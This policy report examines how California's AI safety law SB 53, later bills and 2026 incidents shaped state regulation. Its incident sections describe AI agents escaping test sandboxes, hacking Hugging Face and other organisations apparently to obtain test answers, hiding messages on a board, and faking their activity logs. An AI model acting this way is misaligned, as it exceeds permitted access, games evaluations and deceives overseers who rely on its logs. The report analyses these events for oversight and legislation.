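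The audits in the two chatbot bills of 2026 would have checked whether companion chatbots (built for personal or emotional conversation) were safe for children. The bills might still have reached some frontier developers, and TechNet, a trade association that had opposed SB 53, described them to the committee as negotiations over audits "for frontier AI models". But a developer could have passed such an audit without showing anybody how it tests whether its models help with biological weapons.

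The comparable bill in 2024 was SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, banned unreasonably risky releases and allowed suits for damages. In 2025 it was SB 53 itself, which briefly included an audit of whether developers followed their own protocols. SB 53 had no liability provisions even when it included the audit. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which summarizes the July 2025 draft, has a section headed "No Liability".

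There was one strong bill, then a weak one, then none. Most of the drop came between the first two, before Newsom signed SB 53, and his veto of SB 1047 explains that part much better than SB 53 does. SB 53 might explain the last step, from a weak audit proposal to none.

The number of AI bills is weak evidence of whether pressure for stronger rules fell. The Los Angeles Times counted roughly 50 in 2024, and Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Bills*, an online catalogue, had about 65 for the 2025–26 session by spring 2026. These counts are hard to compare because the first covers one year and the second a two-year session, and the catalogue includes bills on school facilities and film tax credits. They do suggest that legislators had not lost interest in AI as a subject.

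### What did Wiener expect?

On February 9, 2026, Wiener told the State of the Net conference in Washington that third-party audits could eventually return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 had been in effect for a little over a month, and he said it was too soon to judge how well it worked.

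The prediction was a polite way of saying that Newsom was the obstacle. Newsom's term runs until January 2027, so Wiener was in effect writing off the 2026 session. He was in a good position to know, having worked with Newsom on SB 53. He was also defending a law he had just passed, and it would have been awkward to call it inadequate so soon. But he could have said that transparency was enough, and he didn't. (Newsom's position changed later in the year, which Wiener evidently did not foresee.)

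Legislators who expect a veto may not bother to write a bill, even if they want one. If most legislators shared Wiener's view, the lack of frontier bills in 2026 may reflect the expectation of a Newsom veto as much as the effect of SB 53.

### Where did the attention go?

The first dispute after the signing was over children's use of chatbots. On October 13, 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee. As introduced, the bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children and made developers classify their systems by the harm they could do to a child, with stricter safety requirements for the riskiest, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The narrower version Newsom vetoed would have kept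 companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit conversation. He instead signed the milder SB 243, which requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

In *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026), published in mid-January, Axios expected chatbots to dominate the legislative session. Bauer-Kahan was planning a new bill similar to the vetoed chatbot bill, and Senator Steve Padilla wanted a four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots for children under 12. Bloomberg Law's *Bills from 2025 Get Last Chance in Sacramento* (2026) reported that later that month senators kept SB 300, a 2025 bill on chatbots and sexually explicit material, alive just before the deadline for carrying bills over. Axios mentioned SB 53 as a law that had just taken effect and that people in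 Washington were fighting over. Nothing in its preview suggests that anyone in Sacramento planned to add to the law.

Legislators also had a legal reason to prefer child safety. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that started a federal legal campaign against state AI laws, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the order suggested leaving child safety to the states. A child-safety chatbot bill was therefore less likely to end in a fight with the federal government. Bauer-Kahan, however, dismissed the White House's threats and told Axios that Congress was "a much bigger threat".

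The other major theme was work. Bauer-Kahan wanted companies to disclose how they use AI in the workplace, so that the state could prepare for its effects on the economy. Legilist's catalogue for the session includes bills on workplace AI tools, workers' data, AI's effect on the labor force, and notice to workers who lose their jobs to technology. One of them, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 947, became law on September 30, 2026, according to California Senate District 5's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026). It stops employers from letting AI fire or discipline workers on its own. Newsom had vetoed SB 7, a broader bill on AI in employment, the year before.

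Newsom's own initiatives in these months followed the same pattern. In March 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop tougher standards for the AI that California buys. The Office of the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* describes a plan for the state to vet suppliers partly on how they "attest and explain" their safeguards against illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech. The press release mentions catastrophic risk only in a list of things that California's existing laws already address.

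The order called for a plan but set no standards itself, and the plan relied on companies describing their own policies, much as SB 53 does. Purchasing rules can still have a strong effect, because companies want to keep a customer as large as California. The order also allowed the state to separate its approval of suppliers from the federal government's if necessary, a response to the Trump administration's disputes with AI companies over government contracts.

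The second order, on May 21, dealt with jobs. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), the order directed agencies to study severance standards, employee ownership and "universal basic capital", to build a public dashboard on AI's effects across the economy, and to recommend within 180 days how to update the state's law on advance notice of layoffs. Newsom also invited all Californians to an online exercise in deliberative democracy about AI and chose the workforce as its subject.

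In the announcement, Newsom said California had led on "innovation, safety, and transparency" but "must think bigger", referring to the economy. His office presented SB 53 as an accomplishment that other states had copied and did not suggest that it needed strengthening. Up to late May 2026, then, the governor was acting as if he had already dealt with frontier safety.

### The ballot measure that would have slowed developers down

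The main exception came from outside the Legislature. Californians can put a proposed law to a statewide vote by collecting enough signatures. On December 1, 2025, Alexander Oldham filed initiative 25-0034, which would have gone much further than SB 1047. Oldham lived in Point Richmond, in the East Bay, and had no experience of political campaigns.

Oldham's amended *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), submitted on January 5, proposed a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The governor would have appointed three members, the Attorney General two, and the leaders of the two legislative houses one each. The commission would have regulated companies that do substantial AI research in California, meet at least two size criteria (such as a $10 billion valuation or 500 AI staff), and control a system above a capability threshold set by the commission. Until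 the commission set that threshold, a system would have qualified if its training had used more than 10^26 operations, or if it could pass the licensing exams of at least three professions or work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

Each company would have needed a "protection plan" for five kinds of harm: lost jobs, threats to safety, loss of human control, damage to democracy, and concentration of power. The company would have had to prevent, reduce or compensate for the harm. This is much broader than SB 53, which covers only catastrophic risk.

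The power to delay worked by comparing companies with one another:

1. The commission certifies companies whose plans match "demonstrated best practices", meaning practices that at least one frontier company has already put into effect.
2. A certified company that wants to expand its AI's capabilities gives 14 days' notice and can then go ahead, unless the commission issues an emergency order.
3. A company without a certificate gives 45 days' notice, during which the commission can assess the likely harms and object.
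4. The commission can delay that company for up to 180 days, but only if it finds that the plan is materially inadequate, that a certified company has shown something better to be feasible, that the gap creates a material risk, and that delay is needed to stop the company from getting ahead of more careful rivals.

The scheme was meant to remove the advantage a company gains by cutting corners. It also addressed a common objection to safety mandates, that regulators don't know what is technically possible, because a competitor would already have done what was required. But except under emergency orders, the scheme could be no stricter than the most careful company in the industry. The text expressly barred the commission from delaying every company, and the commission could not hold a company back for failing to solve a problem that no company had solved. Emergency orders required substantial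 evidence of something like an imminent catastrophe or loss of control, and lapsed after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing and extended them, for up to 60 days.

A company that defied a delay or emergency order could have been fined up to 20 percent of its California revenue for the period of the violation. For a company with $2 billion in such revenue, the maximum fine would have been $400 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a neutral summary by the California Legislative Analyst's Office, adds that executives could have faced personal penalties of up to $1 million per violation and, for some willful conduct, two to six years in prison. Some private individuals and organizations could also have sued to enforce the act. The office estimated the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees and fines on the companies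 would generally have covered.

Parts of the draft were rough. One interim trigger for notifying the commission was a 20 percent improvement on any of several standard benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Leading models already scored around 90 percent on MMLU, so a 20 percent gain was impossible. The other triggers would have caught most new models, but a better-resourced campaign would probably have noticed the error.

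The initiative did not reach the ballot. On February 5, the state cleared it to start collecting the 546,651 valid signatures it needed, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. On February 26, the state's initiative coordinator, Joan Hackeling (2026), told county clerks that Oldham had withdrawn it, in *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*.

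Oldham told Politico that OpenAI had pressured him into dropping this measure and a companion one after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). The connection raised the suspicion that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, was behind the proposals. Oldham said he had written them himself, with legal help from chatbots.

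Oldham might have failed for lack of money anyway. Initiative campaigns in California cost nearly $8.5 million on average in 2024, or about $15 for each required signature, according to Ballotpedia (2025). At that rate, he would have needed about $8.2 million. His measure shows that someone could draft a much stronger law than SB 53 and take it through the state's first formal steps. It is weak evidence of public pressure, because almost nobody had the chance to sign it.

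### Did the public lose interest?

The other ballot campaigns don't show whether pressure fell after the signing either. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed an initiative in October 2025 that revived much of the vetoed AB 1064 and added independent safety audits. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) wrote in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, that the initiative had strong public support and that they expected it to qualify for the November 2026 ballot. In July 2026 the California Secretary of State (2026) listed it as failed for lack of signatures.

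The apparent collapse in support came months after the sponsor had shifted to another measure. OpenAI had been promoting a rival children's measure, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported that in January the two organizations dropped their separate efforts and announced a joint one. Bauer-Kahan complained that she had no say in the joint measure and that its enforcement was not what she would have liked.

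Signature counts depend on money and organization at least as much as on opinion, so these campaigns don't show whether Californians wanted stricter rules for frontier AI more or less than before SB 53. In any case, favorable polls had not prevented the veto of SB 1047. The campaigns do show that child safety attracted more organized backing than the commission on frontier AI. A well-known advocacy group and then OpenAI supported child safety, while the commission's backer was Oldham.

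### Why did nobody bring back the frontier audit?

Apart from SB 53 itself, fear of a veto is the most obvious explanation, and Wiener's remark supports it. But Newsom had also vetoed a strict chatbot bill, and legislators responded by introducing two more, with yearly audits. Both passed their first houses with enough support to keep advancing in May. Newsom could veto these bills too, so if that threat had been enough to deter legislators, it should have deterred them here as well.

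The difference may be that Newsom had signed a frontier bill but vetoed the main chatbot bill, and legislators tend to return to bills that failed. If SB 53 did reduce pressure for stronger rules, it may have done so because the state had already acted, the law was new, and other problems had no law at all. The comparison is imperfect because chatbot bills had other advantages, including parents' concern and some protection from Trump's order.

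Lobbying is another possible explanation. CalMatters (2025) described "another year of aggressive lobbying by tech companies" and showed that SB 53 was one of many bills that came out weaker. Proposals to make data centers disclose their water and power use failed, while one that only let regulators look into the matter passed. Six bills on algorithmic pricing shrank to one. The companies were also preparing for the 2026 elections. The industry's new political committees predated SB 53, so the law can't have caused their spending. The prospect of that spending may have made some legislators cautious, but they still took up chatbots and workplace AI, where the same industry had a lot at stake.

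Wiener's own plans probably mattered more than most legislators' would have, because he had written both frontier bills. By February 2026 he was running for former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. His talk in Washington was largely about federal policy, and he said SB 53 would make a good national standard. That gave him little reason to argue in Sacramento the same year that the law was too weak. No other legislator took over the subject of binding duties for frontier developers.

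The drift toward narrower bills had also begun before SB 53, though SB 53 may have sped it up. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* noted that in 2024, while SB 1047 got most of the publicity, more targeted bills passed the Legislature much more easily, including one requiring companies to offer free tools for detecting AI-generated content. By the end of the 2026 session, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, described a growing focus on particular high-impact uses of AI, such as employment decisions and chatbots.

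Illinois offers a rough comparison because it had no frontier law when its 2026 session began. Steptoe's tracker lists three separate proposals there that included third-party audits of frontier developers, and the legislature passed one of them, SB 315, in May. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the biggest developers, both supported it publicly, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The idea was missing that spring from California, the one state that had already debated it twice and had a law in place. This fits the view that SB 53 relieved pressure in California, though Illinois also had a different governor and had not been through a contentious veto.

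The pressure began to return in June, from a company that had endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted by the committee that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block a release.

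## What happened when SB 53 met its first serious incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into another company's servers. A state official later said that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident. More cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta became public over the following weeks, and the law didn't cover those either. Californians have learned about these incidents from the companies involved, outside researchers whom OpenAI let in, and the press.

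### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 16 Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that it had stopped an AI agent that broke into its systems. On July 21 OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a more capable unreleased model.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a "sandbox", an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was an internal service for fetching software, and told them to hack only within it. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet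 access, and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test.

*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), written by legislative staff for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a Politico report of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody was physically hurt. When OpenAI came forward, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken Hugging Face customers' data.

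The day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after that model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### Was it a "critical safety incident"?

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, so they are easy to rule out. The break-in hurt nobody, and the losses at Hugging Face were far below $1 billion. Even "loss of control", which best describes what happened in July, counts only if somebody dies or is injured.

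The remaining item, deception of the developer by its own model, is the only one that requires no actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its conditions shortly after OpenAI's announcement and found it unclear whether the law covered the break-in. More evidence has come out since.

Until late August, it was debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but perhaps they had simply used every means available, and nobody outside the company knew whether they had hidden what they did. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. It is hard to call that anything but deception, and developers use such logs to find out what their agents have been doing.

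The exception for evaluations is narrower than press coverage suggested. It applies only to the deception item, and only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably fell outside the exception because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. KQED also described an April test that is closer to what the exception seems meant for, in which an early Mythos model from Anthropic got out of a closed environment after a researcher dared it to.

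The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in was too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. Anyone arguing that the condition was met would still have to explain how stealing test answers shows a greater risk of a disaster on that scale, and OpenAI could reply that every more capable model raises that risk a little.

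A developer has nothing to report unless all these conditions hold. This is probably the best defense of Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, who told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His conclusion was reasonable, but the lack of actual harm and the doubt about catastrophic risk are much safer grounds for it than the fact that OpenAI was running an evaluation. He also spoke before METR's findings came out. The 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so the evidence of faked logs could have reopened the question.

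A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a weak answer when a developer's own models did the hacking, though it would be a good one if criminals had broken into OpenAI's payroll system.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the deception item makes the developer settle whether a model deceived anyone and whether the public is in more danger before it owes the state a report. Incident reports are supposed to help the state answer those questions. In this case, outside investigators didn't publish evidence about the logs until late August. A report wouldn't have added much anyway, since SB 53 asks for little and OpenAI's public statement of July 21 covered most of it.

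### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several triggers for a report, and he is probably right.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. Two of them fit the facts well. The first is a model acting on its own in a way no user requested, and nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. The second is a critical failure of technical controls, which fairly describes the escape of 700 agents from a sandbox. The theft or escape of model weights doesn't fit, because a model can break into outside computers without its weights being moved. The bill didn't require that anyone be hurt or that the model deceive anyone, and it made no exception for evaluations.

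OpenAI would still have had some room to dispute whether SB 1047 applied. The bill covered only models above its computing and cost thresholds, and the developer would have estimated the cost itself. The break-in also had to increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, though it didn't have to cause one. Read literally, that test might not have been met, because the break-in may have revealed an existing danger without increasing it. SB 53's wording is easier to satisfy on this one point, since an incident only has to demonstrate the increased risk.

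If the bill did apply, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General. That might have gained the state very little in the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI went public five days after Hugging Face did. The deadline could have mattered more for the irregular activity that, according to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting as early as May. If that activity had counted as a safety incident, the Attorney General would have heard about it weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

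SB 1047's toughest rule would not have stopped the test, because its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI would have had to protect its models with reasonable cybersecurity measures, but lawyers could have argued for years about whether this sandbox met that standard.

Wiener spoke more favorably of SB 53 in July. He told KQED that it was still strong, that he had worked hard to produce a "meaningful and impactful" bill that Newsom would sign, and that the work wasn't finished. By September he was saying that events had proved the critics of SB 1047 wrong.

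### The hearing on August 10

Snow was speaking at a joint hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity. Jacqui Irwin, who chairs the cybersecurity committee, said the hearing had been scheduled before the break-in became news, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The hearing was about how AI is changing cybersecurity, and the staff's stated aims did not include a review of SB 53.

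The companies' opening remarks were mostly about defense. John Lindsay of OpenAI said that attackers were getting more out of AI than defenders were and that his company wanted to close the gap. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that California's security staff had found 40 vulnerabilities in a short time using the company's ordinary models. Both welcomed a state program for AI cyber defense that Newsom had announced that day. Lindsay also described the break-in to legislators and said it showed why the work "must be taken seriously".

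Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that when SB 53 passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for an incident report. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

She was not accusing any company of breaking the law. But her committee had helped write the bill, and she should have been among the people best placed to know outside Cal OES and the companies. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. Cal OES can share them with the Legislature but doesn't have to, and CalMatters noted in 2025 that legislators might get only redacted versions. People outside Cal OES therefore can't tell how many reports it received in a given year, or whether it received any.

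In the briefing paper for the hearing, the committee's staff described the reporting duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. They left out deception, the only item that could have applied to the break-in. If the staff of the committee that worked on SB 53 summarized it this way, companies and Cal OES may well have read it the same way.

### What the investigators agreed not to examine

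OpenAI gave two outside groups, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research, access to investigate. Much of what the public knows about the agents' behavior, including the message board and the faked logs, comes from their late-August report. OpenAI did not have to let them in, and it deserves some credit for a report that made its systems look alarming.

But OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Mission Local reports that the company limited the investigators to an 18-day period, from June 26 through July 13, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's relevant safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

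These limits matter for SB 53 because a large developer has to comply with its own frontier AI framework, which must describe how it manages risks from internal use, including models that get around its oversight. To judge whether OpenAI had complied, an investigator would need to know what safeguards it had in place, what it knew, and when it acted. The report could explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had followed its framework. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite red flags. He thought the researchers had done a good job but had barely addressed the company's own failures.

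The audit that Wiener removed from SB 53 in 2025 would have checked whether the company had kept its promises, but only from 2030.

### More incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 logs of its own tests. Guru told legislators that the company had found three cases where someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's models then used basic techniques to break into real organizations' systems, as if these were part of the exercise. She said that the models hadn't affected any customer data and that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the attacks. The company stopped its testing, notified the organizations, and asked an outside group to review what had happened. Anthropic published its findings on July 30.

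The Anthropic cases fit SB 53's definition even less well than the attack on Hugging Face. By Guru's account, the models hid nothing from Anthropic, so the deception item doesn't apply. Models entered three organizations' systems without permission, and SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to tell the state. Arnold and Llerena argued in July that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report but shouldn't be necessary. They would prefer to base reporting on how much an event could teach the government about the risks, for instance because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure.

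Anthropic also found these cases only because it went looking after a competitor's embarrassing incident. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the law doesn't specifically require developers to search old test logs. In July KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic, among frontier developers, had disclosed such failures, and that the others' silence didn't mean they had none. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout soon afterwards, and that OpenAI's agents had been involved in another months-long breakout before the attack on Hugging Face.

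In early September Reuters linked OpenAI to another case, in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered neither this case nor those at Anthropic and Meta.

In August OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold in OpenAI's safety policy because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required a report the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds, but the September 2025 cuts removed that requirement. Under the signed law, OpenAI did not have to tell the public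 before it released the model. Until then, it only had to send Cal OES confidential, periodic summaries of any assessments it had made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

### The Attorney General's inquiry

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack, and in September he subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, as reported in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subpoena demands evidence without accusing OpenAI of wrongdoing, but it could cover matters that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave alone. Members of Congress had also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

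Bonta could also sue OpenAI for penalties under SB 53. A case over the missing incident report would be hard to win, because he would have to prove every condition of the deception item after Cal OES said the event didn't qualify. A case over OpenAI's framework looks more promising. If OpenAI had promised specific safeguards for internal testing and failed to apply them, he could sue even if no critical safety incident had occurred, but a vague framework would leave him little to enforce.

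### The law's record so far

Most of the published frameworks, SB 53's most visible product, are not new. The Legislature acknowledged in the act that the major developers had already made publishing such documents an industry practice. The law added a duty to keep publishing them and to follow them.

SB 53 did not stop companies from weakening their safety promises. KQED cites a 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain levels of danger. SB 53 lets developers make such changes to their safety frameworks as long as they publish and justify them.

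The first public allegation of an SB 53 violation came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the model had reached the high-risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. The group inferred this from what OpenAI had published, which falls well short of proof. A year earlier, the allegation would have had no basis in California law, because OpenAI's framework was then only a voluntary promise.

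As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53, and Bonta's inquiry is the nearest thing to enforcement. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is roughly what happened in 2026. A watchdog group made the first allegation, reporters uncovered the German case, and the Attorney General opened his inquiry after companies had made their own announcements.

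ARI had an interest in making SB 53 look weak, because it was arguing against using the law as a national standard. People whose ideas shaped the law are more sympathetic but see some of the same problems. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call SB 53 "a critical first step" and hope that the evidence it produces will lead to better policy. One of the group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led Newsom's expert panel and has since joined Anthropic. They also write that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. When their report came out in November, basic questions were still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Legislators were questioning AI executives again by late October, according to Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call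 for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*.

The first official figures are due in 2027, when Cal OES begins publishing yearly summaries of incidents and the Attorney General begins publishing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports. If other developers read the threshold as Cal OES did in August, the incident summary could be very short.

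## Did independent safety audits come back?

Independent safety audits came back only as an option. On September 9, 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Newsom signed two laws on outside audits of AI, but neither requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state to approve organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors.

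Some coverage got this wrong, including the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Gizmodo reported that SB 813 creates a commission to write safety standards, but that was true of the bill only until August 24.

### What the two laws do

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for becoming an "independent verification organization", or IVO. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but it can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The law sets no date for approving the first IVO.

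The agency must also convene AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies in working groups on standards, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. Each IVO will send the state a yearly report on its own methods and funding, but not on the companies it has assessed.

AB 1405 regulates "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out these audits. The definition probably includes checking whether a large developer follows its frontier AI framework, because SB 53 requires the developer to do so. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably falls outside the definition, unless the test is part of such a check.

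The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets fairly detailed independence rules. Auditors may not review their own work, look for a job with a client during the audit, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from working for a client for a year after the audit, but the final law does not. The audit report must list any deficiencies, describe whether the client followed its internal safety protocols, and disclose what the auditor could not check. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

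The auditor has to give this report to the client. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

### What happens to a developer that refuses an audit?

Suppose a large frontier developer plans to release a new model in 2027 and doesn't want an outside auditor. SB 813 expressly allows it to develop and release the model without one, and AB 1405 places no duties on developers. The company must still comply with SB 53 by disclosing in its transparency report how much third parties were involved in assessing the model's risks, even if they weren't involved at all. If the company committed to an outside assessment in its framework, it must either get one or publish a revised framework with its reasons for the change.

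If the company changed its mind and commissioned an audit in 2027, it could hire anyone it liked, because there may be no approved IVOs or registered auditors that year. The audit would give the company an outsider's view of its weaknesses and something to show customers. If someone later sued over harm from the model, a court could treat the audit as relevant evidence if it followed a standard identified under SB 813, but there may be no such standard by then. The audit would not exempt the company from any part of SB 53.

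An audit could also create evidence that a company violated SB 53, if the auditor finds that it broke its own framework. So a developer that expects to fail an audit has a good reason not to ask for one. This is the main weakness of voluntary audits, and neither law fixes it. Some companies may have to be audited anyway, because Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July requiring yearly audits of large frontier developers.

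A developer that chooses to be audited will have a lot of influence over what the auditor examines, as OpenAI had over the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to state an audit's scope and disclose any gaps within it, but a client can still negotiate a narrow scope.

Paying for audits is another problem. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the investigation. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. Neither law specifically covers such free access, though the Government Operations Agency could do so when it writes the rules for IVOs.

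### Did SB 53 or the summer's incidents move SB 813?

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, according to CalMatters' summaries of its versions. In March McNerney replaced the whole text with a bill that had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Under the bill, a developer sued over an injury or property damage could use a certificate as a defense.

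The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) objected that SB 813 would let certified companies escape responsibility even when they were negligent. It also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. The committee argued that SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of safety, while SB 813 would set a maximum, because a company would only need to do enough to keep its certificate. A coalition of consumer and technology policy groups doubted that any American organization could qualify as a certifier, except perhaps the bill's sponsor, Fathom.

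McNerney agreed to a weaker protection. A court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the person suing could present evidence to the contrary. The Senate Appropriations Committee shelved the bill in May 2025 anyway.

He brought it back on January 5, 2026, just over three months after Newsom signed SB 53. The legal protection was gone, and the version that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) summarized would instead have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission with the power to designate IVOs. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 that month.

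In June McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced that they would make their bills work together. SB 813 now required the commission to write two sets of standards for auditors. One would measure whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the other whether it went well beyond them. The standards would have been voluntary, according to McNerney's office (*Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*), but the state would have set them. On July 1 the Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill 11–2.

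OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face eight days later. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and both sets of standards, gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, and added the clause saying that nobody has to undergo an audit. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the amended bill 67–6 on August 30 and that no senator voted against it.

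SB 813's main idea predated the incidents, and the biggest change after them weakened the bill. The incidents may still have helped it pass. Seven senators had voted no in January and none did in August, and Newsom referred to "recent incidents" when he signed the two bills. But a weaker bill also attracts fewer opponents, and it's unclear from the votes whether the incidents or the weakening mattered more.

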